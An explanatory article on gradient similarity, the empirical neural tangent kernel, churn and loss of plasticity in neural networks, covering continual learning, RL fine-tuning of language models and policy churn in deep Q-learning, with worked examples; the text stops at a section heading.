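# Gradient similarity across training samples, loss of plasticity, and diversity in fine-tuned language models

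## What are gradient similarity, churn and loss of plasticity?

When a neural network trains on one example, its outputs on other examples also change, because it uses the same parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) for all of them. Gradient similarity measures how strongly two examples are coupled in this way. Much of the usefulness of neural networks depends on this coupling. For example, training on some photographs of cats improves the recognition of cats in new photographs. But the coupling can also spoil outputs that were already right.

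Churn is the change that a training step causes in a network's outputs on examples outside that step's batch. Loss of plasticity is the decline, over long or changing training, of a network's ability to learn new things. Researchers in continual learning, where a network trains on a stream of changing data or tasks, report that the two tend to appear together, along with gradients that have grown more similar. In 2025 a group of researchers applied this finding to language models to explain why models trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers come to solve a narrower range of problems.

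### A training step and its side effects

Suppose a network outputs a single number $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is an example and $\theta$ is the list of parameters. The per-example gradient $g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as that parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction in parameter space that increases the output on $x$ fastest.

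A loss function scores how far the output is from what it should be. Half the squared distance from a target value is a common choice. Gradient descent lowers the loss on $x$ by moving the parameters a short way along $g(x)$, forwards if the output should rise and backwards if it should fall:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\ell'(x)\,g(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\ell'(x)$ is the loss derivative, the rate at which the loss on $x$ changes with the output. When the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the target, the loss derivative is the output minus the target.

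Now consider another example, $x'$, that had no part in the step. If the step is small, a straight-line approximation gives the new output on $x'$: the old output plus the dot product of $g(x')$ with the change in the parameters. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Putting the step into this approximation gives

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\big[g(x')\cdot g(x)\big]\,\ell'(x)$$

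So the output on $x'$ changes by the product of the negative learning rate, the dot product of the two gradients, and the loss derivative at $x$. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives this standard result.

Gradient similarity is the dot product in the brackets. If it is zero, a small step on $x$ leaves the output on $x'$ unchanged. The two outputs move in the same direction if it is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative.

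A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. Gradient alignment is the cosine of that angle, which ignores the lengths. Suppose a network has only two parameters, with $g(x)=(1,2)$ and $g(x')=(2,1)$. The dot product is 4, each vector has length $\sqrt5$, and the cosine is $4/5$, or 0.8. Doubling both vectors raises the dot product to 16 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an output on $x$ that is 3 below its target, one step on $x$ raises the output on $x'$ by 0.12 with the original gradients and by 0.48 with the doubled ones. This side effect quadruples although the gradients' directions haven't changed, so larger side effects alone don't show that gradients have become more aligned.

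The formula holds only for small steps because it drops terms that grow with the square of the step. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update using running estimates of recent gradients, and then the simple dot product gives only a rough guide to the change on $x'$.

### The kernel and its effective rank

The empirical neural tangent kernel, or empirical NTK, is a table of the pairwise gradient dot products for a set of examples. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)$, computed at the network's current parameters. In the two-parameter example, both diagonal entries are 5 and both off-diagonal entries are 4. The diagonal entries govern how far a step on an example moves that example's own output, and the off-diagonal entries govern how far it moves the outputs of other examples. *Towards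 Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes the off-diagonal entries as creating the generalisation from one input to another.

The word "empirical" matters because the kernel of an ordinary network can change during training, as *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes, and with it which examples the network treats as similar. In theory, a suitably initialised, very wide network trained with a very small learning rate has a kernel that stays almost constant, so the idea that gradients become more alike over training only makes sense for ordinary networks.

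When the gradients of many examples point in nearly the same direction, a few directions carry most of the kernel's weight. Effective rank is a count of those directions. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, compute it from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches along each of its principal directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

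$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10, and one dominant share gives a value close to 1. The small kernel above has singular values 9 and 1, so its effective rank is about 1.4, although its algebraic rank is 2. Wang and colleagues also count the directions needed to cover 99% of the squared singular values. This count is 2 for the same matrix, because the larger direction covers only 98.8%. Ranks reported in different papers are therefore not always comparable.

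### Churn and interference

Training normally uses a batch of examples at a time, so the output on an example outside the batch changes by the average of the formula above over the batch. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) expresses churn in this form, as minus the learning rate times the average product of kernel entry and loss derivative. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) coined "policy churn" for rapid changes in which actions a game-playing program prefers, many of them possibly unnecessary.

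Churn is a change in a model's outputs, for better or worse. Interference is the effect of training on one example on performance on another, and it is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Calculating interference from churn also requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x'$. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) shows that, for a small step, the change in the loss on $x'$ is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients. Each loss gradient is the gradient of the output on that example multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

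The extra factor can flip the sign. Suppose two photographs have nearly identical per-example gradients, but one's output should rise and the other's should fall. Their gradient similarity is high and positive, yet every step on one makes the other worse. If both outputs should rise, a step on one improves the other. High similarity means that training on one example has a larger effect on the other, and the targets determine whether that effect helps or hurts.

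Terms and measures vary between papers. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses "interference" only for the harmful case and calls the helpful one "transfer". *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that related quantities are also called "stiffness" and "elasticity". Some papers take the cosine between loss gradients instead of output gradients. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) fills a matrix with such cosines and reads many negative entries as a sign that the network cannot reduce its loss on some inputs without increasing it on others. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) applies the cosine to whole subject areas, such as mathematics and question answering, and takes a value near zero to mean that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Cosines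 between loss gradients and between output gradients can have opposite signs for the same pair of examples, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which gradients were used.

### Losing the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A network learned to tell apart one pair of classes, such as cats and houses, then another, such as stop signs and school buses, and so on through thousands of pairs. The tasks do not get harder, so a fall in accuracy on later pairs means that the network is learning less well. In an earlier preprint of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), accuracy on unseen photographs fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level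 of a linear network, which has no hidden layers to learn features.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of skills a network has already learned, whereas loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn new ones. Because of forgetting, a network that trains on one task and then on another usually gets worse at the first. Either problem can occur without the other, since a network that overwrites its old skills may still learn new ones very well, and one that can hardly learn any more may keep its old skills. Churn is obviously connected to forgetting, which is the cumulative effect of negative interference on old examples. Its connection to plasticity is less obvious, but Tang and colleagues argue for it.

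The usual test for loss of plasticity compares a network that has trained for a long time with a freshly initialised one, which has the same design but random parameters. Both then train on the same new task for the same number of steps. If the long-trained network ends up performing worse, it has lost plasticity. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed defining it as the final loss of the long-trained network minus that of the fresh one.

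Dohare and colleagues ran the comparison on a second collection of images, adding five classes at a time until there were 100. A network that kept training as classes were added was at first more accurate than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Past training can help with a new task as well as hinder it, and comparing a continually trained network with a fresh one measures only the net effect.

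One way to remove the head start is to make the new task meaningless. Lyle and colleagues train the network for 2,000 steps to match effectively random targets. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) create targets by adding random offsets to the network's current predictions, so that every network begins the test with about the same loss. They then record the fraction of that loss that training removes. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) instead use a natural task, a language absent from the model's training. They train a copy of the model on it and then discard the copy, so that the test doesn't change the original model.

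These choices affect what a study can find. Suppose one network cuts its loss on a new task from 1.0 to 0.5 and another cuts it from 0.2 to 0.08. The first has the larger absolute improvement, but the second removes a larger fraction of its loss and ends with a lower one. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also distinguishes between failing to fit new training data and fitting it but failing to generalise to unseen inputs. Random targets test only whether a network can fit the data. Dohare and colleagues measure accuracy on unseen photographs, so their figures don't separate the two failures.

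### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses.

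Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large, general body of text, usually with less data and a narrower aim. Some fine-tuning trains the model to imitate written examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Sampling is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, or a very recent copy, rather than from a fixed collection. On-policy training therefore almost never includes responses that the model is very unlikely to produce.

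Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 2 of 8 responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.6 and each wrong one about −0.5. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing.

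The formula for side effects carries over to this setting almost unchanged. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, take the logarithm of a response's probability as the network's output. After a step on response $y$ to prompt $x$, with advantage $A(x,y)$, the log-probability of another response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y'|x')\cdot\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y|x)\big]\,A(x,y)$$

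The advantage replaces the negative of the loss derivative, so a reward or penalty on one problem can make a correct answer to a different problem less likely.

To measure how many problems a model can still solve, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a prompt is correct. If each response is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

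$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. If training lowers $p$ to 0.1%, pass@1 drops by only 0.9 percentage points, but pass@256 drops to about 23%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 can easily rise because of gains on easier problems while pass@256 falls.

Diversity collapse is the narrowing of a model's range of responses after fine-tuning. One symptom is a fall in pass@k at large $k$, but pass@k is an imperfect measure of diversity because a model that solves every problem by the same method would have a perfect score.

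Nguyen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the gradients of different problems becoming more alike as RLVR proceeds. In their account, the model then has difficulty telling the problems apart, so it ends up using a single reasoning strategy and, given many attempts, solves fewer distinct problems than it did before.

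## Why would a network with highly similar gradients treat different examples alike?

Nguyen and colleagues assume that a network struggles to tell examples apart when their gradients are alike. For a squared loss, this can be derived by applying the side-effect formula to all examples at once, step after step. The speed at which the network learns a difference between two examples falls towards zero as the cosine between their gradients approaches 1.

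### How errors shrink

Suppose a network trains on all $n$ of its examples at every step. Let $e(t)$ be the list of its errors after $t$ steps, where each error is the output minus the target. If the loss is half the squared error, added up over the examples, the loss derivative on example $j$ is simply its error $e_j$. One step therefore changes the output on example $i$ by $-\eta\sum_j K_{ij}e_j$, where $K$ is the empirical NTK. The targets don't move, so each error changes by as much as its output:

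$$e(t+1) = (I-\eta K)\,e(t)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for a linear approximation of the network around its starting parameters. Tang and colleagues derive a version for batches, in which an extra matrix sets the errors of examples outside the batch to zero.

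Under this equation, error patterns that are eigenvectors of $K$ change only in size. Each training step multiplies such a pattern by $1-\eta\lambda$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which $K$ stretches it. Any list of errors is a sum of these patterns, and each shrinks independently at its own rate.

Suppose two examples have gradients of length 1 with cosine similarity $\rho$. The kernel then has 1s on its diagonal and $\rho$ elsewhere. The average of the two errors is the shared part, and half the gap between them is the distinguishing part. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the shared part by $1-\eta(1+\rho)$ and the distinguishing part by $1-\eta(1-\rho)$.

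With a learning rate of 0.5 and perpendicular gradients ($\rho=0$), both parts halve at every step. With $\rho=0.99$, each step multiplies the shared part by 0.005 and the distinguishing part by 0.995. After 100 steps, the shared part is almost zero, but $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, of the distinguishing part remains.

Suppose both outputs start at 0 and the targets are 3 and 1. With a gradient similarity of $\rho=0.99$, the outputs after one step are 1.995 and 1.985, both close to the target average of 2. After 100 steps they are about 2.39 and 1.61. With perpendicular gradients, both outputs are within 0.003 of their targets after 10 steps.

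Learning is slow because the two examples' updates nearly cancel. If the targets are 1 and −1 instead, the first example's gradient raises the first example's output by 0.5 in the first step, and the second example's gradient lowers that output by 0.495, for a net gain of 0.005.

Training on one example at a time doesn't avoid the problem. With a learning rate of 1, a step on the first example moves its output to exactly 1 and the other output to 0.99. The next step, on the second example, moves its output to −1 and the first output to −0.97. The outputs keep swinging back and forth, and the swings shrink by only about 2% per round. The similar gradients cause both the slow learning and the large churn here.

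### Why a larger learning rate does not help

Raising the learning rate can speed up the slow part only to a limited extent, because the same rate applies to every part. If $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ for that eigenvalue falls below −1, and that part of the error flips sign and grows at every step. For $\rho=0.99$ the limit is $2/1.99$, or about 1.005. At a learning rate of 2, the distinguishing part would still shrink by only 2% per step, while the shared part would nearly triple in size.

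The best fixed learning rate here is 1, at which the two factors are −0.99 and 0.99. After 100 steps, 37% of each part remains. So the largest safe increase in the learning rate speeds up the distinguishing part a little and greatly slows the shared part.

How evenly a network can change its outputs depends on the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For two examples, this is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 199 at $\rho=0.99$. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) uses the condition number to measure whether a very wide network can be trained, because at the largest feasible learning rate the slowest part of the error decays at a rate proportional to one over the condition number. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé,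 2026) applies the same point to plasticity. If the next task is unknown, the network should be able to move its outputs equally well in every direction, which depends on how uneven the kernel's eigenvalues are, not on how large they are.

When a smaller or larger step doesn't help, changing its direction can. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* proposes an algorithm that multiplies the errors in each batch by the inverse of the gradient dot-product matrix, which cancels the coupling between examples in the batch. The algorithm requires a lot of computation, and it has to move the parameters further when gradients are similar. For gradients of length 1, raising one output by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes a parameter change of length at least 1.4 if the gradients are perpendicular and 14 if their cosine is 0.99. The straight-line approximation may not hold over a change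 that large.

### From two examples to many

If $n$ unit-length gradients have the same cosine $\rho$ between every pair, the kernel has one eigenvalue of $1+(n-1)\rho$, for the error that all examples share, and $n-1$ eigenvalues of $1-\rho$, for the ways in which errors can differ between examples. For $n=100$ and $\rho=0.9$, these are 90.1 and 0.1. The condition number is 901, even though the cosine is lower than in the two-example case, because the larger eigenvalue grows with the number of examples.

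This matrix still has full rank because none of its eigenvalues is zero, so in principle the network can fit any set of 100 targets. But its effective dimension is much lower. The participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is $100^2/8119$, or about 1.2. The entropy-based effective rank described earlier is 2.2.

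Prakash and colleagues use the ε-rank, which is the number of eigenvalues large enough to shrink an error by a chosen factor within the available training steps. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the target is a tenfold reduction. With 100 steps, only the shared direction qualifies, so the ε-rank of the example is 1. With 10,000 steps, all 100 directions qualify. Prakash and colleagues also show that a network cannot learn a task in the available steps if too much of the task's starting error lies in the slow directions. A network with a low ε-rank can therefore learn a task quickly if the task needs only the fast directions.

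Real data have groups, so suppose the 100 examples form two classes of 50, with a gradient cosine of 0.9 within each class and 0 between classes. The kernel then has two eigenvalues of 45.1 and 98 of 0.1. The network can quickly learn to give the classes different outputs but is very slow to learn differences within a class. This kernel suits a task of naming the class, but not a later task of telling members of one class apart.

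All these figures assume that $K$ stays fixed, but the kernel of an ordinary network can change during training, so the equation gives the rate of learning only at one moment. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in deep networks the kernel changes enough that the formula for the trained network's output fails. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds that the usual assumptions behind kernel analysis don't fit common reinforcement learning. The 61% figure assumes that the gradients still have a cosine of 0.99 after 100 steps. Training on the conflicting pair may itself make the gradients less similar, and the remaining difference would then shrink faster.

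The relevant matrix also depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, Prakash and colleagues find that it is the kernel weighted by the curvature of the loss. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$, that weight is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The weighted kernel can therefore collapse when a network becomes very confident on some examples, even if its per-example gradients are no more similar than before.

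### Large entries, high cosines and low rank

A kernel with large off-diagonal entries can still have full rank, although papers on this subject often treat "large off-diagonal entries", "correlated gradients" and "low rank" as one property. Tang and colleagues, for instance, contrast a kernel with positive diagonal entries and zero off-diagonal entries, which has full rank, with practical cases, where off-diagonal entries are non-zero and the kernel lacks full rank. Zero off-diagonal entries are sufficient for full rank in that case, but not necessary. In the example with $\rho=0.9$, every off-diagonal entry is far from zero and the rank is still 100.

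The table compares four sets of 100 per-example gradients.

| Per-example gradients | Off-diagonal entries | Average cosine | Exact rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, cosine 0.9 for every pair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 1.2 |
| The same gradients, ten times as long | 90 | 0.9 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Length 1, ten along each of ten perpendicular directions | 0 or 1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10 |
| All perpendicular, 99 of length 1 and one of length 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.02 |

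In the second row, which extends the earlier example of doubled gradients, the entries grow a hundredfold while the cosines, rank and participation ratio stay the same. At an unchanged learning rate, churn would rise a hundredfold, or training would become unstable. Dividing the learning rate by 100 would restore the old behaviour exactly. A smaller learning rate can therefore correct for growth in the entries alone, but not for a rise in cosine.

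A low effective rank doesn't show that gradients are similar. In the last row, all the gradients are orthogonal to one another, yet the participation ratio is about 1 because one gradient is much longer than the rest. But if gradients have comparable lengths and a high average cosine, the effective rank must be low.

Similarity measures that ignore gradient length discard useful information. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) divides by the average gradient length across examples, instead of dividing each gradient by its own length, to preserve their relative lengths. This makes sense for predicting how training on one example changes the outputs for others, since a long gradient changes them more than a short one at the same angle.

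### Where similarity comes from

The output layer of a network computes a weighted sum of features, which are the activations $h(x)$ of the last hidden layer. For a single output $f(x)=w\cdot h(x)$, the gradient with respect to the weights $w$ is just $h(x)$. So for this layer, gradient similarity is the dot product of the two examples' features, $h(x)\cdot h(x')$. The gradient of the loss has an extra factor, the error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. With several outputs the error signal is a vector $\delta(x)$, and the dot product of two loss gradients factors into

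$$\big[h(x)\cdot h(x')\big]\,\big[\delta(x)\cdot\delta(x')\big]$$

For a classifier, the error signal $\delta(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. If there are three classes and the network still gives each a probability of one third, the error signals of two examples have a dot product of $2/3$ when the examples share a class and $-1/3$ when they don't. If the features are similar, a gradient step on one example therefore lowers the loss on others of its class and raises it on the rest, even though the gradients of the network's outputs might be nearly the same for all of them.

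Earlier layers have the same structure. The gradient for the weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$ is the activation of $k$ times the sensitivity of the output to the input of $j$. Multiplying two examples' gradients weight by weight and summing over a layer gives the similarity of their incoming activations times the similarity of their backpropagated sensitivities. Rosseau and colleagues write the whole kernel as a sum of such products over layers. Two examples can therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients in a layer if either factor is small, but high similarity requires both to be large.

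Feature vectors can be similar just because they share a large common component. For example, $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of $100/101$, or about 0.99, even though the parts that identify each example are perpendicular. A network whose activations share a large constant offset will have highly aligned gradients in its output layer, whatever it has learned about the examples.

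Nonlinearity makes a network treat different examples less alike. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. After a training step on $x$, the change in output at $x'$ relative to the change at $x$ is the value for a linear network multiplied by the fraction of the units active on $x$ that are also active on $x'$. Training on one input therefore hardly affects inputs that activate different units, which He and Su call local elasticity. On two artificial datasets, the correlations between the change at $x'$ and its distance from $x$ were −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks and −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size.

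The effect can also reveal groups that the labels don't contain. When a network was trained to tell mammals from vehicles, its outputs changed more similarly for two cats or two dogs than for a cat and a dog, and clustering the changes separated cats from dogs. The clustering worked better with trained weights than with random ones, so the coupling is partly learned.

The factorisation does not hold when a network uses the same weights in several places. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) shows this for image networks that apply one filter across a whole picture. The gradient for a shared weight is the sum of the contributions from every place, and the dot product uses only these sums. Language models apply the same weights at every token, so the gradient of a response is also a sum, and two responses can have similar sums without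 resembling each other token by token.

### What "treats them alike" means

Charpiat and colleagues define the similarity of two inputs by how hard it is to change a network's output on one without changing its output on the other. This definition concerns changes in output. Does it also imply anything about the network's current outputs?

In the extreme case, where two per-example gradients have a cosine of exactly 1, the network's outputs for those examples are equal. This has been proved for single-output networks whose last layer is linear and shares no parameters, with or without a standard activation function after it. In the linear case, the gradient contains the last layer's input features and the derivative for the output bias, which is always 1. Two gradients that point the same way and share that entry must be identical, so the features and outputs are identical too.

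A cosine below 1 between two examples' gradients doesn't guarantee similar outputs. Examples with features $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ have output-layer gradients with a cosine of 0.99, but output weights of $(0,50,-50)$ give them outputs of 50 and −50. Equal outputs don't imply similar gradients either, because a network can produce the same output for different reasons, as Charpiat and colleagues point out.

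When two examples have highly aligned gradients, a training update moves the network's outputs on both by about the same amount. The gap between the outputs barely changes, so the network can keep distinctions it has already learned, but it can't quickly widen or narrow the gap. The algebra therefore supports the claim that similar gradients make new distinctions hard to learn, but it doesn't by itself show that a model stops telling apart problems it could tell apart before.

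### When coupling helps and when it harms

Training on one example helps another with an aligned gradient when their errors have the same sign and harms it when the signs differ, as with the two photographs earlier. Researchers were studying both effects in 2019, before the recent interest in plasticity.

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) defines stiffness as the cosine between two examples' loss gradients, or just the sign of their dot product. If stiffness is positive, a small gradient step on one example lowers the loss on both. In image classifiers, stiffness within a class was high from the start, and stiffness between classes rose during training. In a network trained on 100 classes of images, classes from the same broader category were also stiff with one another, although training never used those categories. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence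 follows from another, stiffness between classes began below zero, as the three-class calculation above predicts.

Fort and colleagues also found that stiffness fell to zero once the networks began to overfit, even between examples of the same class. This is compatible with the report from continual learning that gradients grow more alike as networks lose plasticity, because the two studies measure different gradients. Charpiat and colleagues warn that once a network has fitted its data, the remaining loss gradient points in random directions with respect to the outputs. The cosine between loss gradients can then drop to zero while the cosine between output gradients stays high.

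The harmful side is called gradient confusion. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De and colleagues, 2019) bounds how negative the dot product of any two loss gradients can be. It proves that, under standard smoothness conditions, training with a constant learning rate quickly approaches a good solution, then stalls at a distance from it that grows with this bound. It also shows that, at standard random initialisations, deeper networks have more confusion and wider ones have less. In the two-example case with targets of 1 and −1, the starting outputs of 0 give loss gradients with a dot product of −0.99, close to the worst possible. If both targets were 1, there would be no confusion, and the first step would remove nearly all of the error.

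The coupling that can hide a real difference between examples can also filter out noise in their labels. Suppose the targets 3 and 1 are noisy measurements of a true value of 2. After one step, the network with aligned gradients outputs almost exactly 2 for both, and the remaining difference, which it learns slowly, is only noise. Charpiat and colleagues saw this at a larger scale when they trained a network to align building outlines with satellite images, using outlines that were themselves badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error had fallen from 18 pixels to 3.5, which they thought was the best the task allowed. They attribute the result to the network averaging the labels of examples it treats as similar.

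*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) argues that networks generalise because similar gradients from different examples reinforce each other. Suppose the gradients of two examples each have one component of their own and one shared component. The summed gradient contains each separate component once and the shared component twice, so training learns the shared pattern faster. For $m$ examples with gradients of equal length, the squared length of the sum is about $m$ times that of a single gradient if they are perpendicular and $m^2$ times if they are identical. The initial rate at which the loss falls is proportional to this squared length, so with 100 examples the loss falls about 100 times faster if the gradients are identical. A component shared by many examples is also more stable, because removing one example hardly changes it.

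Chatterjee tested the idea with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, shuffling the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The network eventually fitted all five versions perfectly, but it took longer the more labels were shuffled, and it learned the correctly labelled images before the others. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate gradient similarity as the cause, because label noise changes more than the gradients' angles. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* also reports a result that fits: gradients within a class became less aligned as generalisation got worse. But in a follow-up quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that the connection between alignment and generalisation "is complicated". One complication is that a few difficult examples dominate the total gradient once the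 network has learned the ordinary ones.

If a network had no coupling between examples, its kernel would be diagonal. It would learn every training example at full speed, but nothing would carry over to unseen inputs. Xiao and colleagues study this trade-off in extremely wide and deep networks, where the scale of the random initial weights determines which of two regimes applies. In one, the kernel's entries become nearly equal with depth, so one eigenvalue is huge and the rest are tiny. Training then fails, though some ability to generalise persists. In the other, the kernel becomes well conditioned, and the network fits its training data easily but behaves on new inputs "like hash functions", which map similar inputs to unrelated outputs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, in this limit, good conditioning seems necessarily to bring poor generalisation, and they leave open whether the result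 carries over to ordinary networks.

Coupling is most dangerous when the targets move with the outputs, because coupling that only slows learning towards fixed targets can then make learning diverge. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the future reward of each possible action, and computes the targets partly from the network's own estimates. A step that raises one estimate can raise others through the kernel, which raises the targets, and the estimates can grow without bound. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* gives a condition that prevents this when the kernel is constant. With a typical discount of 0.99 on future rewards and evenly sampled data, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of the kernel must sum to no more than about 0.5% of the diagonal entry. The paper calls this condition extremely restrictive, and training can succeed without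 meeting it.

Rosseau and colleagues therefore consider an even kernel ideal only before the task is known, and they don't try to keep gradients perpendicular throughout training. Once the task is known, gradient descent should learn features by concentrating the kernel on the directions that the task requires. In their view, the harm occurs when a direction has collapsed before a later task requires it.

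## How much does training on one batch change a network's outputs elsewhere?

The side-effect formula predicts that training on one batch changes outputs on other examples, but not whether those changes are large in practice. Most measurements come from reinforcement learning programs that each train on a single task, either playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot. Later work studied churn across sequences of tasks.

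### How often one update changes the preferred action

In deep Q-learning, the greedy action is the one with the network's highest estimate of future reward in the current game state. Each training step uses a small batch of the program's stored experience, called the replay buffer.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, a DeepMind paper, measured how often one update changes a network's greedy action, the one it rates highest. It compared each network with a copy one update older, on states sampled from the replay buffer, for two agents on 15 Atari games. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. DoubleDQN's buffer holds a million steps of play and its batch only 32, so almost none of the sampled states were in the batch.

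One DoubleDQN update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. DoubleDQN makes about 10 million updates during training, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

Many of these changes undo earlier ones. In R2D2, the greedy action generally differed from the starting one in not many more states after 100 updates than after 20. Many changes also don't affect the score. On Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after performance had stopped improving. In Catch, a toy game where a paddle has to meet a falling ball, the late changes were concentrated in states where the choice of action didn't matter.

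Image classifiers seem to churn much less. In a preliminary test, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for each image about 10 times on average over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, so each update changed the labels of roughly 0.1% to 1% of images.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses a related measure, the gap between successive policies, and describes a late phase of training in which the policy settles down. In the DeepMind counts, churn fell late in training for R2D2, which fits this description, but not for DoubleDQN.

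### Where the changes come from

The DeepMind researchers removed possible causes of churn one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy, so changing data was not the main cause. It also stayed high when they replaced the network's moving targets with the rewards the program went on to collect. Offering the full set of Atari actions in every game, which makes some actions redundant, also had little effect, and most switches were not between equivalent actions.

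Two interventions did reduce churn substantially. One was freezing all but the last layer partway through training. Freezing removes the earlier layers' contributions to the kernel, so the result fits the idea that coupling between states drives churn. But it also leaves far fewer parameters to change, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of coupling.

The researchers also tried widening the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest estimates in a state. A change of 0.02 in one estimate can switch the greedy action if the top two estimates are 5.00 and 4.99, but not if they are 5 and 3. Churn fell when they used a variant of Q-learning that lowers the estimates of inferior actions.

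They concluded that the most likely cause is the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which each update can affect every state.

### Churn as exploration

A program that always takes its greedy action may never discover better ones, so deep Q-learning usually adds a small chance of a random action, 1% in DoubleDQN. When the DeepMind researchers set this chance to zero after a short initial phase, DoubleDQN still learned well in many games. They attribute this to churn, which keeps changing the greedy action, so the program still tries different actions.

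To test this, they had the program act with an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates. This removed most of the churn from its behaviour while the network itself kept learning as before. Scores fell in some games, and when they also removed the random actions, performance collapsed in most games.

However, far less churn would have been enough, since a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. R2D2 also depended more on random actions, and without them its performance seemed to suffer in half the games. Churn can therefore be useful in moderation, and removing it might also reduce exploration.

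### The chain effect

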